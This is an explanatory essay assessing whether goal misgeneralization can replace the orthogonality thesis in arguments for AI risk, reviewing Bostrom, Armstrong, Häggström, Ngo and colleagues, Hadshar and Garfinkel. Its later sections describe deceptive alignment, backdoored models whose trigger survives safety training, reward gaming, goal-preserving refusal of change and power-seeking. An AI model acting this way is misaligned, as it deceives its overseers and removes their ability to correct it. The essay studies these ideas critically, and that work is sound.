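# Can goal misgeneralization replace the orthogonality thesis in the argument for AI risk?

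## What the orthogonality thesis says and what it was used for

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It became a premise of the early case that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic, because it implies that the intelligence that makes a machine dangerous would not necessarily make it kind. The best-known illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

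Later versions of the case for AI risk depend less on what kinds of mind could exist and more on how engineers train AI. Many of them rely on goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal its makers did not intend. If goal misgeneralization can replace the orthogonality thesis, the case no longer needs an abstract claim about possible minds. Otherwise, arguments that cite only goal misgeneralization are incomplete. Whether it can replace the thesis depends on what the thesis contributed to the original argument.

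### Goals, capabilities and training

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Someone saving for a house has saving as an instrumental goal and perhaps a comfortable life as a final one. Capability is skill at predicting, planning and acting effectively, whatever the goal. These definitions don't require feelings or consciousness. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* uses a behavioural test, under which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has making ice cream as one of its goals.

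Engineers mostly train modern AI systems rather than writing such goals into them line by line. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning. The designer supplies a task and a reward signal, a number that scores how well the system did. An algorithm then adjusts the system to do the task better, and after enough rounds the system can become highly competent. The designer chooses the reward, but the adjustments produce whatever goal the system ends up with.

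Training cannot cover every situation. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent after a distribution shift but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Similarly, suppose a support agent is praised every month for closing requests quickly, in an office where the problems are easy and a closed request nearly always means a satisfied customer. After moving to a branch with hard problems, the agent still closes requests just as skillfully but leaves the customers' problems unsolved.

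The early case also used instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Bales and colleagues point out that an AI whose goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. Bostrom lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, reasoning better, having better technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal can give an agent reason to seek more resources. An agent that wanted 32 paperclips and had made them could still use more resources to check the count repeatedly, so long as it had nothing better to do.

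The early argument combines the two theses. A very intelligent AI could have nearly any final goal, and a wide range of final goals give reasons to acquire resources and remove obstacles. A very intelligent AI could therefore have reasons to act against human interests, without malice or any error of reasoning. This conclusion is only about what is possible, because the premise about the AI's goals is only about what is possible.

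### Bostrom's thesis and its limits

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. The thesis is that these points fill nearly the whole graph, so "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He gives deliberately strange examples, such as an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, or about calculating the decimals of pi for ever. He argues that human minds form a small, tight cluster within the space of possible minds, and that intuitions formed within it are a poor guide to minds outside it.

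The thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of "intelligence" as something like instrumental rationality, meaning skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be a superb planner and so count as intelligent in this sense. He treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational being would grasp and obey, a machine could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them.

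David Hume held that belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, learning more about the world cannot by itself give an agent a new goal, and the thesis seems to hold. But Bostrom does not want the thesis to depend on Hume's view, so he offers three ways it could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivating belief. An agent might be highly intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. Or engineers might build a system so alien that it has no clear counterpart to beliefs and desires.

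He also allows some marginal exceptions to the thesis. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold very complex goals, because these take up memory. A goal has to be connected to an agent's decisions before it counts as the agent's goal, and that takes processing power. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A footnote adds a more general limit. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and it "does not imply that it would be practically easy" to give a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) some arbitrary goal or one that respects human beings. If goals are hard to instil, a team may fail to give an AI the goal it intends, whether that goal is benevolence or making paperclips.

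Since the thesis doesn't predict what any particular AI will do, Bostrom suggests three ways to predict it. The designers may succeed in giving the AI the goal they want. The AI may be a copy of a human brain and inherit its motives. Or it may be possible to infer an AI's intermediate aims from instrumental convergence, even when its final goal is unknown. None of these describes a system that picks up an unplanned goal during training. That omission was typical of the time. In the Future of Humanity Institute's interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel recalls that Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* has only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning in its chapter on loading values into AI.

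The paper draws the guarded conclusion that nobody can "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence or humility. It also makes the bolder claim that an AI caring only about the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. That may well be true, but it is a claim about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis is not evidence for it.

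### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong, who wrote the longest early defence of the thesis, argues that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any goal, once two kinds are excluded. The first is goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He concedes at the start that these make the thesis false if it is taken literally. For example, an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay efficient, and it is hard to see how it became so. The second is goals so complicated that describing them would take five planets' worth of material.

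He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reward-maximizer that works for any reward signal. No computer could run AIXI, and its computable relatives need impractical amounts of computing power. To extend the argument to physically possible machines, he imagines giving such a super-agent a goal, G, and asking it to design an ordinary machine that will pursue G. Anyone who thinks no efficient machine could have goal G must also think that the super-agent would fail, that a human society would fail even if it worked on the problem for a million years, and that no course of reinforcement learning could produce such a machine.

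For AI at the human level, Armstrong points out that people's goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and that people will do a still wider range of things under threat of death. A designer could build a similar threat into an AI by adding a simple component that checks progress towards a goal G and punishes the rest of the system when progress stalls. For AI beyond the human level, he uses an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions, and answers them accurately. If a lesser AI with goal G could ask the oracle which action would best serve G, the two together would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies orthogonality must therefore also deny that an oracle could be built.

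That is a good argument for its conclusion. Predictive skill looks reusable, and it would be odd if it stopped working whenever the user's purposes changed. But the argument concerns what somebody could assemble on purpose. Armstrong says he will not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense", only that certain states are possible, and he grants that his results do not prove the thesis for agents people could build. He notes that real teams will use specific methods and probably aim at a narrow target in the space of goals. For them, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

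### The weak form and the strong form

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that a highly intelligent agent could exist with almost any final goal. The strong form adds that such an agent need be no more complicated or less efficient than the task of achieving the goal requires.

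The entry explains the difference with a story about aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would plan ahead and remember to eat. According to the strong form, an agent that pursued paperclips as a final goal could be at least as good at making them as a superintelligent person who did it for the money. A sceptic might accept the weak form but object that a paperclip-maker may need a blind spot to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and that the blind spot may limit its intelligence. The strong form rules out such a limit. Neither form covers goals that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

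Arbital offers several arguments, and they do not all reach equally far.

Hume also separated statements about what is from statements about what ought to be. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a question of fact, and an agent can answer it without taking a view on whether paperclips are worth having. Two agents could therefore use the same machinery to predict outcomes but rank those outcomes in opposite orders. The entry acknowledges a gap in this argument, since an efficient agent also has to decide which questions deserve its computing time, and that looks like a value judgement. Instrumental convergence fills the gap, because an agent can have reason to do science in order to make paperclips, even if it has no curiosity of its own.

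According to the argument from reflective stability, a sufficiently intelligent agent will keep its goals over time because it judges each proposed change by the goals it already has. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and objects to them now. A sufficiently intelligent paperclip-maximizer would likewise refuse a change of goal, since the change would mean fewer paperclips.

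The third argument is based on actual designs. Theorists have written formulas for agents whose utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, can be set to any goal. The formulas are far from practical. As of early 2017, the most advanced designs able to reason about themselves needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the propositions they considered. Arbital replies that anyone who thinks every AI must end up valuing all sentient life has to hold the rather odd belief that these designs can be made efficient for that goal but not for making paperclips.

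A more popular argument is weak even according to the entry that presents it. The argument is that the space of possible minds is so large that it must contain nearly every kind of mind. By the same reasoning, some possible minds believe that two plus two is five. That may be true, but those minds could be feeble or very unlikely to occur in the real world.

The thesis claims that at least one possible agent exists for each goal, so some designs may still be incompatible with some goals. For example, AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI, can be formulated to care only about direct functions of its sensory data, and that design would be hard to rework to care about the amount of diamond in the world. In the comments on Arbital's entry, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, called 99 per cent confidence in the thesis far too high. His doubts are not reassuring, because he thought that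 if some goals are unavailable to powerful systems, human values are much more likely than paperclips to be among them.

### Three claims under one name

The same entry lists two practical conclusions for which orthogonality is a premise. One is hopeful: it is possible to build a nice AI. The other is that people may try to build a nice AI and fail, and that the AI will not then decide to be nice of its own accord. Arguments for AI risk have drawn on the thesis for three claims, which are easy to run together:

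- The possibility claim: a highly capable AI with harmful goals could exist.
- The no-automatic-correction claim: becoming more intelligent does not by itself give an AI good goals.
- The likelihood claim: AI built by the methods in use will probably have goals its makers did not intend.

A printing press can print almost any string of letters. That does not mean a misprint in the first edition will survive into the second, since a proofreader may catch it, and it certainly does not mean that most books are gibberish.

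The weak form is more than enough for the possibility claim. As Dung observes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the thesis covers almost every goal, and the case for risk needs only some bad ones. He adds that engineers can already train a system to excel at maximizing more or less any reward function, including ones that correspond to nothing sensible. One AI trained on a boat-racing game learned to collect points by steering in circles instead of finishing the race. Dung leaves open whether this also holds for systems with the breadth of skill that a superintelligence would need, and his argument assumes that the reward function determines the system's final goal.

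The orthogonality thesis only partly supports the no-automatic-correction claim. The weak form refutes the view that sufficiently intelligent agents necessarily have good goals, because one possible counterexample is enough. It has no bearing on whether a particular AI that starts with a bad goal will keep it as it grows more capable. A highly intelligent agent with goal G could be possible even if every AI that people actually improve drifts away from G as it improves. The strong form helps a little more, because it implies that a bad goal need not make an agent less competent, which removes one source of pressure to abandon the goal.

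The argument depends mostly on reflective stability, which is argued only for an agent that already has a definite final goal, understands what a change to it would do, and has some control over whether the change happens. Bostrom notes that even such an agent might adopt a new final goal to become a more trustworthy partner in a bargain, or because one of its goals is to become a different sort of agent. A system still in training may meet none of these conditions, since the training algorithm changes it from outside and it may not have a settled goal to protect.

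Neither form supports the likelihood claim, because both are about which agents could exist. Estimating a probability requires information about which agents people will build: what the builders aim for, what methods they use, and how those methods go wrong. At most, accepting the strong form rules out the objection that dangerous goals are improbable because a capable agent could not have them without some serious defect.

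### From possibility to likelihood

Writers on AI risk have often moved from the first of these claims to the third without saying so. The name makes this step easy, because "orthogonal" in statistics is commonly understood to mean "uncorrelated". If goals were uncorrelated with everything else about an AI, it would get a good goal only by chance, out of a vast number of possible goals. One critic of the thesis ran two small informal polls on what it implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Somebody pointed out that respondents who picked "no relationship" might have taken it to mean "no strict logical implication". The samples are too small to show much about how common the confusion is, but the difference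 between the results suggests that the phrase is easy to read both ways.

The founding texts are partly to blame for the confusion between which goals are possible and which are likely. Armstrong first claims that certain agents "can exist" and then offers what he calls a still weaker thesis, that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. He seems to mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but many readers will take him to mean that intelligence is no evidence about goals, which is a far stronger claim. As a commenter on the forum post *orthogonality is expensive* rightly points out, the thesis is that for any goal some possible AI would try to carry it out, while people who argue that doom is likely really mean that a generic AI made by humans will not have recognizably human values.

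*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. If most possible final goals would also lead an agent to seek power, then nobody should be extremely confident, before deployment, that a new system will not seek it. This reason for caution follows from our ignorance of the system's goals and needs no estimate of how AI will turn out, but it does not show that a new system will probably seek power. That conclusion would require treating the goals of future AI as a random sample from all possible goals, which they are not. Bales and colleagues, following the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, point out that human intentions, technical limits and training materials will all constrain the goals that AI systems actually develop, so orthogonality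 could be true but irrelevant to those goals. They add that if there are strong reasons to think the constraint is an illusion and that future goals will be close to arbitrary, those reasons "deserve to be stated more clearly than they have been".

Critics of the thesis sometimes make the reverse mistake of treating an argument against likelihood as an argument against possibility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence is bound up with values from the start. That could count against the likelihood claim if AI resembled evolved minds in the relevant way, but it does not show that a paperclip-maximizer is impossible. Dung makes the same point about the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If Railton is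 right and a superintelligence would very probably have decent goals, the orthogonality thesis would still be true, but it would no longer be a reason to worry.

The criticism about sliding from possibility to likelihood therefore applies more to one way of using the thesis than to the paper that introduced it. In a footnote, Bostrom disclaims any inference about what is easy to build, and his conclusion is about what we cannot assume. The thesis is a good answer to people who think a smart enough machine must be good, but it is not an estimate of risk.

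### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection to the early argument. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The first is about general intelligence, which is human intelligence, but more of it, across virtually every domain. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. The argument is therefore invalid, because "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises.

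Neither general nor instrumental intelligence seems to serve for both premises. People, who have general intelligence, reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and act on the revision. A system that far exceeded humans in every domain should be able to do the same, so it is not obvious that every goal could survive such reflection. Game-playing programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence, but they threaten nobody because they have no access to anything beyond the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about the world outside the game and work out, for instance, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can do this should be unable to notice that some things matter more than winning. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances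 of winning" but cannot think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. The line between the two thoughts seems arbitrary to them.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, but argues that it would judge them by the goals it already has. If an AI that aims to maximize paperclips were asked whether protecting ecosystems might be a better goal, it could only compare the two by how many paperclips would result, and by that criterion keeping its current goal is nearly always better. Häggström answers the claim that the Go program cannot have certain thoughts by distinguishing being able to consider a proposition from being led to accept it. The program can consider whether killing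 everyone has negative utility, but if "utility" means games won, it will correctly conclude that killing everyone does not.

Others have added support for this reply. Dung argues that skill at moral reasoning is separate from moral motivation, so a superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and have no inclination to act on them. Bales and colleagues note that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without first going through a major change in values, and that their general intelligence did not stop them.

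Häggström has the stronger case on whether the argument is valid. An agent that can look beyond its given task for new means does not thereby acquire a new standard for judging ends. But his defence assumes an agent with a stable final goal against which it tests every proposal. He admits some circularity here, and concedes that a sufficiently strong form of moral realism would defeat the argument. Asked why the paperclip-maximizer could not come to see that another goal was worthier, he replies that if it did, maximizing paperclips had never been its final goal. That follows from the definition of a final goal, but it leaves open whether the AI systems that people build will have final goals in this sense. Humans mostly seem not to, and Häggström himself attributes their flexibility to a lack of insight into what they want.

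He also offers a more useful way to picture the disagreement, which he credits to Armstrong. In this picture, an AI's goal moves through the space of possible goals as the AI reflects and improves, and the question is where it can stop. It can stop almost anywhere if orthogonality holds in full, but in only one place if morality compels every sufficiently intelligent agent. An intermediate possibility is that there are a limited number of stopping points, each attracting the goals that start near it. The starting point that training provides would then matter a great deal.

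The dispute with Müller and Cannon is thus about automatic correction. It barely affects the possibility claim, since they accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and it provides no figure for the likelihood claim. A premise meant to replace orthogonality has to address all three claims. One convincing case of a capable system with a harmful goal would be enough to establish the possibility claim. The no-automatic-correction claim requires some reason to expect a bad goal to persist as the system becomes more capable, whether the pressure to change comes from its own reflection or from further training. The likelihood claim requires evidence about how often the training methods developers use produce unintended goals, and whether those goals last after deployment.

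## Goal misgeneralization as a replacement premise

In his 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Garfinkel said that many of the newer arguments for AI risk came down to a couple of recent blog posts. Two years later, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, gave those arguments a full-length treatment. They complained that earlier writing mostly used abstract concepts from classical AI and had little contact with the way engineers now train systems. Their own argument starts from training. With goal misgeneralization where orthogonality used to stand, it runs roughly as follows:

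1. Developers will train AI systems that have broad capabilities and plan towards goals.
2. In some situations unlike those in training, the goal a system has learned will depart from the goal its developers intended.
3. The system will remain capable in those situations.
4. The goal it pursues there will be ambitious enough for instrumental convergence to apply.
5. Nothing will correct the goal in time.

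Therefore some AI systems will probably try to take power from people. Like the older argument, this one assumes that such a system could succeed.

Premises 2 and 3 together amount to goal misgeneralization. The other three need support of their own.

### What each premise adds

The orthogonality thesis is about agents that already have final goals, so anyone who replaces it with a claim about training must also explain why a trained system would have goals. Ngo and colleagues say a system has a goal if it consistently chooses what to do by predicting which actions will bring about certain favoured outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, a program that learns a summary of its current state, a transition model that predicts the next state after each action, and a reward model that scores states. It generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the expected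 reward and refines its plan towards the better sequences. If the reward model reliably picks out certain outcomes in the world, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. Many other networks lack these separate parts, and how much they plan implicitly was an open question when the paper appeared. Ngo and colleagues claim only that planning will become much more common, because it makes good use of limited data.

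Ngo and colleagues use a rule of thumb to predict which goals a system will learn. Other things being equal, training favours goals that correlate more consistently with reward, whether or not they are the intended ones. When the people who rate a system's answers hold false beliefs, convincing answers earn more reward than truthful ones. A system might also learn a goal tied to the feedback mechanism itself, such as the number its supervisor records. Or a goal may correlate with reward by accident. In one experiment, an agent that needed keys to open boxes kept collecting keys long after it had more than it could use. Researchers usually treat faulty rewards as a separate problem, called reward misspecification, and reserve "goal misgeneralization" for cases like the keys, where the reward was right but the agent still learned the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues think any of these routes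 could be enough to make the second premise true, so it could hold even if goal misgeneralization in the narrow sense is rare.

A system that lost its capabilities when its situation changed would be broken rather than dangerous. In PlaNet, errors in the transition model cause bad predictions and failed plans, whereas the system can plan well for the wrong outcome if the error is in the reward model. Improving the transition model makes the system more competent, but if the reward model is biased, it also makes the system better at pursuing the wrong goal.

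Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, doubts that in practice a system's skills generalize so cleanly when its goals do not. Her example is an image classifier that learned to treat a ruler in a photograph as a sign of a malignant tumour. That worked on its training data, but on more varied photographs the classifier would simply be bad at diagnosis. Developers are unlikely to deploy a system that fails so visibly. If she is right, the third premise holds mainly for wrong goals that still produce good results on everything developers check.

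The fourth premise concerns how ambitious an AI's goals are. Even a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to survive, because, as the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", but that reason lasts only until the coffee arrives. Ngo and colleagues therefore focus mainly on broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. They expect such goals partly because a goal without restrictions can be simpler to represent than one with them. For example, "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English", and InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that learned to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. Developers may also train systems directly on long projects, such as scientific research or running an organization. People often broaden their own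 goals too. Humans evolved to want their neighbours' approval, and some now seek it from millions of strangers.

The French example shows only that a goal can extend to new tasks. A system that follows instructions in every language need not have any goals about the next century. An agent that hoards useless keys is a very clear case of goal misgeneralization, but it threatens nobody. The argument from the orthogonality thesis avoids this problem because the thesis allows for almost any goal, including ambitious ones.

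The last premise is that neither the developers nor the system itself will correct its bad goals. Developers could keep training a system until those goals disappeared, but this could fail because of what Ngo and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Suppose training rewards one action while the system's present goal favours another. A system that cares only about immediate results takes the action its goal favours and scores badly, and training changes it until it behaves. A system with a long-term goal and enough understanding of its situation can take the rewarded action for now. Scoring well protects its goal from change and makes people more likely to deploy it, after which it can act on that goal. In one experiment, researchers deliberately trained language models to switch to bad behaviour after a certain date, and in the largest models the switch often survived safety training. This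 is evidence that hidden bad behaviour can last once it exists, but not that it would arise without being deliberately trained in.

All five premises are predictions, and the argument works only if all five are true. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent. These figures are only illustrative and leave out other routes to disaster, but they show how much changing the premise weakens the argument. The older argument needed no such estimates because it concluded only that a catastrophe was possible.

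### How reviews and official reports use the premise

Ngo and colleagues do not mention the orthogonality thesis in the main text or the notes. They cite Bostrom's 2012 paper, but only for instrumental convergence and the distinction between final and instrumental goals.

Hadshar's version of the argument has a similar structure. Some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk, some of those will develop goals that conflict with human goals, some of these will seek power, and this will permanently disempower humanity. Orthogonality is not one of her premises. She gives two ways the conflicting goals could arise: specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but misses their point, and goal misgeneralization. She found strong evidence for specification gaming but called the evidence for goal misgeneralization "reasonably speculative". Every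 example she found came from a demonstration rather than a deployed system, and none had caused real-world harm.

The premise has since appeared in an official document, the second *International AI Safety Report*, written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name three conditions for losing control of AI: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. They list goal misgeneralization under propensity, beside misspecified goals, and explain that a model may "draw incorrect general lessons from its training data". Elsewhere they refer to research on "how agents retain capabilities but pursue unintended goals", which fairly summarizes premises 2 and 3. Their discussion of loss of control does not mention orthogonality. It is also more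 cautious than the five-premise argument. They write that misalignment makes loss of control more likely, that somebody could also direct an AI to undermine human control on purpose, and that experts disagree widely about the probability.

The quality of the evidence is disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It assesses whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and produced results that would carry over to real use. Goal misgeneralization is one of eight properties reviewed, along with agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. It is rated "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations. This rating concerns the strength of the evidence, not the size of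 the risk. The review also does not model how the eight properties would combine, and the five-premise argument depends on a combination. It describes the theoretical case for loss of control in terms of convergent instrumental goals and the dynamics of optimization, again without orthogonality.

The newer argument for AI risk still relies on instrumental convergence but mostly leaves out the orthogonality thesis. Whether the argument can work without that thesis is a separate question.

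### What a misgeneralizing agent proves

A misgeneralizing agent combines a particular level of skill with a particular unintended goal, which is one of the combinations the orthogonality thesis allows. An actual agent of this kind shows that the combination is possible, so it is better evidence for that possibility than any thought experiment. A single clear case would refute the belief that a competent agent always has the intended goal.

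The known cases may not be clear examples of goal misgeneralization. Hadshar points out that researchers could observe only how these systems behaved, and that the systems may have been following a bad rule of thumb rather than pursuing a goal. The distinction matters less under Armstrong's behavioural test, which counts an outcome as an agent's goal if the agent reaches it from many starting points. Hadshar considers a similar answer, that a capable system is misaligned for practical purposes if it behaves just as it would with the wrong goal.

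The larger limitation is that the evidence covers only the levels of capability tested so far, and each new generation of models can extend it only to that generation's level. An agent far more intelligent than any human could ask whether its goal is worth having, which an agent in a maze cannot do, and some philosophers think it would then change its goal.

Their objection depends on moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anybody thinks about them. Suppose there are moral facts, and that a good enough reasoner can discover them, much as it can discover that 17 is prime. An AI able to outwit humanity would have to reason well about almost everything, and it would be strange if ethics were an exception. A fully rational agent that understood that suffering is bad and that paperclips have no value in themselves would act accordingly. Parfit's example of a man who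 doesn't mind agony on future Tuesdays is supposed to show that some preferences are mistakes, which clear thinking would remove. A sufficiently intelligent AI would therefore abandon a bad goal.

This objection applies wherever the bad goal came from, so evidence that training often produces bad goals does not answer it. Moral realists can even use a standard example of misgeneralization in their favor. Evolution selected human ancestors for passing on their genes, but humans came to care about other things. Ngo and colleagues treat this as an analogy for an AI that learns a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earned the same or nearly the same reward during training. A moral realist can reply that some of those other things really are worth caring about, and that people came to value them partly by thinking.

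The usual answer is that knowing what is good need not motivate anyone to do it. Clever psychopaths, for example, may understand that cruelty is wrong and not care. Realists respond that even psychopaths care about their own pain, and that people who ignore what they know suffer from a weakness of will that an ideally rational machine would not have. A better answer separates procedural rationality, which means weighing evidence, avoiding contradictions and choosing effective means, from substantive rationality, which means caring about what is actually worth caring about. Greater intelligence plausibly improves procedural rationality. But an agent that wants only paperclips need not contradict itself, so making it more consistent would not change its goal. A moral realist can accept this and also accept the orthogonality thesis. To reject the thesis, a realist has to hold that moral facts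 exist, that intelligence is enough to find them, and that finding them is enough to motivate. The last two claims are much harder to defend than the first.

The rebuilt argument could survive even if the realists were right that extremely intelligent machines would correct their own goals. A catastrophe requires only an AI capable enough to overpower people, and AI might reach that level well before it reaches the level at which it would correct its goals. Moral insight would not guarantee safety either, since an AI that discovered the true morality might not give human wishes the weight its developers intended.

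Still, the argument needs some claim about what intelligence does to goals, at least up to the level where an AI becomes dangerous. Ngo and colleagues make one in passing when they consider the idea that a highly capable model would understand what its developers wanted and adopt that goal. They answer that "the model does not select goals by itself", because the training algorithm selects them, favouring goals that are simple and earn high reward. That is a good answer for a system still in training. They add in parentheses that the model would not "have a reason to favor aligned goals all else equal". This restates the no-automatic-correction claim, which a moral realist would deny. Arbital's entry on orthogonality addresses the realist position directly. It contrasts the thesis with several views, including the prediction that a paperclip-maker would reflect on its goals and "reject them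 as being stupid". Goal misgeneralization has no bearing on that prediction.

### Arbitrary goals and likely goals

Another difference is that the orthogonality thesis permits almost any goal without predicting a particular one, whereas goal misgeneralization predicts goals that led to good performance in training. A customer-service AI might end up wanting closed requests, pleased customers or high scores in a database, but there is no reason to expect it to care about something unrelated to its training, such as grains of sand on a beach. This makes goal misgeneralization far more useful for forecasting, and researchers can test it. However, people who rely on it instead of orthogonality can no longer argue that a goal picked almost at random would probably be bad for people.

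"Close to what training rewarded" can be misleading, though, because two goals are close in this sense if they earn about the same reward in the situations that training contained. If *R* is the intended way of scoring situations and *R′* is the one the system learned, training can push *R* and *R′* together on those situations, but it doesn't limit how far apart they are elsewhere. For example, giving honest answers and giving answers that raters believe may be almost indistinguishable while the questions are easy, but they differ greatly once the raters can no longer check the answers.

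Deceptive alignment would remove even this kind of closeness. An AI with any long-term goal, even counting sand grains accurately, would have a reason to score well in training so that it could pursue that goal later. Ngo and colleagues therefore say that planning towards *arbitrary* broadly scoped goals could become persistently correlated with high reward. Good behaviour in training would then be almost no evidence of the AI's final goal. The newer argument again depends on the older one here, because it assumes that a very capable agent could have more or less any long-term goal, but it adds a reason why training might fail to remove such an agent.

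### Process orthogonality

Garfinkel accepts the orthogonality thesis in principle but rejects what he calls the process orthogonality thesis, the idea that giving a system capabilities and giving it goals are independent processes. People who hold this idea imagine one group of researchers making machines steadily more intelligent while another group has to work out which goals to put into them before they become dangerous.

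He argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that technology rarely develops like this. A thermostat's metal strip changes shape with the temperature and cuts the current. Because of this strip, the thermostat can keep a room at a steady temperature, and it is useful to describe it as trying to do so. The rules that programmers wrote for the chess computer Deep Blue both directed it towards winning and made it good at doing so. A reinforcement learning system starts out behaving more or less randomly, and its goals and competence develop together as it receives feedback.

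Garfinkel's longest example is a housecleaning robot. If engineers reward it for reducing dust, it will throw away dusty valuables and tear open cushions to get at the dust inside, so nobody will want to use it. To build a robot that anyone would call good at cleaning, the engineers first need a way to give it roughly the right goal. A lack of progress on goals therefore holds back progress on useful capabilities, and he concludes that there is less of a race between the two than in the classic story.

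He allows that the two processes can separate to some degree. A minus sign in the right place in Deep Blue's code might produce a fairly capable program that tries to lose. Better hardware helps systems whatever their goals. A discussion of *orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes the ability to design an AI for any goal from an AI's ability to switch between arbitrary goals while it runs. A planner with a separate reward model, like PlaNet, comes closest to being able to switch goals this way, since in principle engineers could replace the reward model and keep the rest.

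Process orthogonality is more practical than the orthogonality thesis, since it concerns how people build agents and not merely which agents are possible. Unlike goal misgeneralization, it doesn't address how a finished agent will behave in a new environment. It can be false while both of the other claims are true. The same rewards taught the key-collecting agent both to seek keys and how to find them, which is the entanglement Garfinkel describes, yet its goal still diverged from the intended one when the environment changed.

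Entanglement makes some bad goals less likely, because developers would notice a dust-obsessed robot long before it became superintelligent. But Garfinkel describes an "unhappy valley" in which methods for giving AI its goals are good enough to produce a system people want to use, but not good enough to get the goals right. An AI for planning cities might be such a system, because flaws in a city plan are harder to see than a ruined sofa. He also grants that a system's goals might look right in one narrow environment and turn out to be subtly different in another. This is goal misgeneralization, the kind of case the five-premise argument needs.

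### Whether a near miss is enough

Garfinkel doubts that a slightly wrong goal would lead to catastrophe. If an AI kills people and uses their atoms for engineering projects, he says, its developers have "probably missed the target by quite some way". He adds that small changes to a neural network's parameters usually produce small changes in behaviour, which is why training can improve a network step by step. He says he is not an expert on robustness.

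The point about parameters is sound, but it concerns small changes to a network in a constant environment, whereas goal misgeneralization occurs when the environment changes and the network doesn't. When the interviewer raised this, Garfinkel answered that systems in unfamiliar environments mostly became incompetent, and that researchers expected more sophisticated future systems to pursue a different goal competently. His argument therefore gives good reason to think that training will not suddenly produce a dangerous system, but less reason to think that a system will behave well in an unfamiliar environment.

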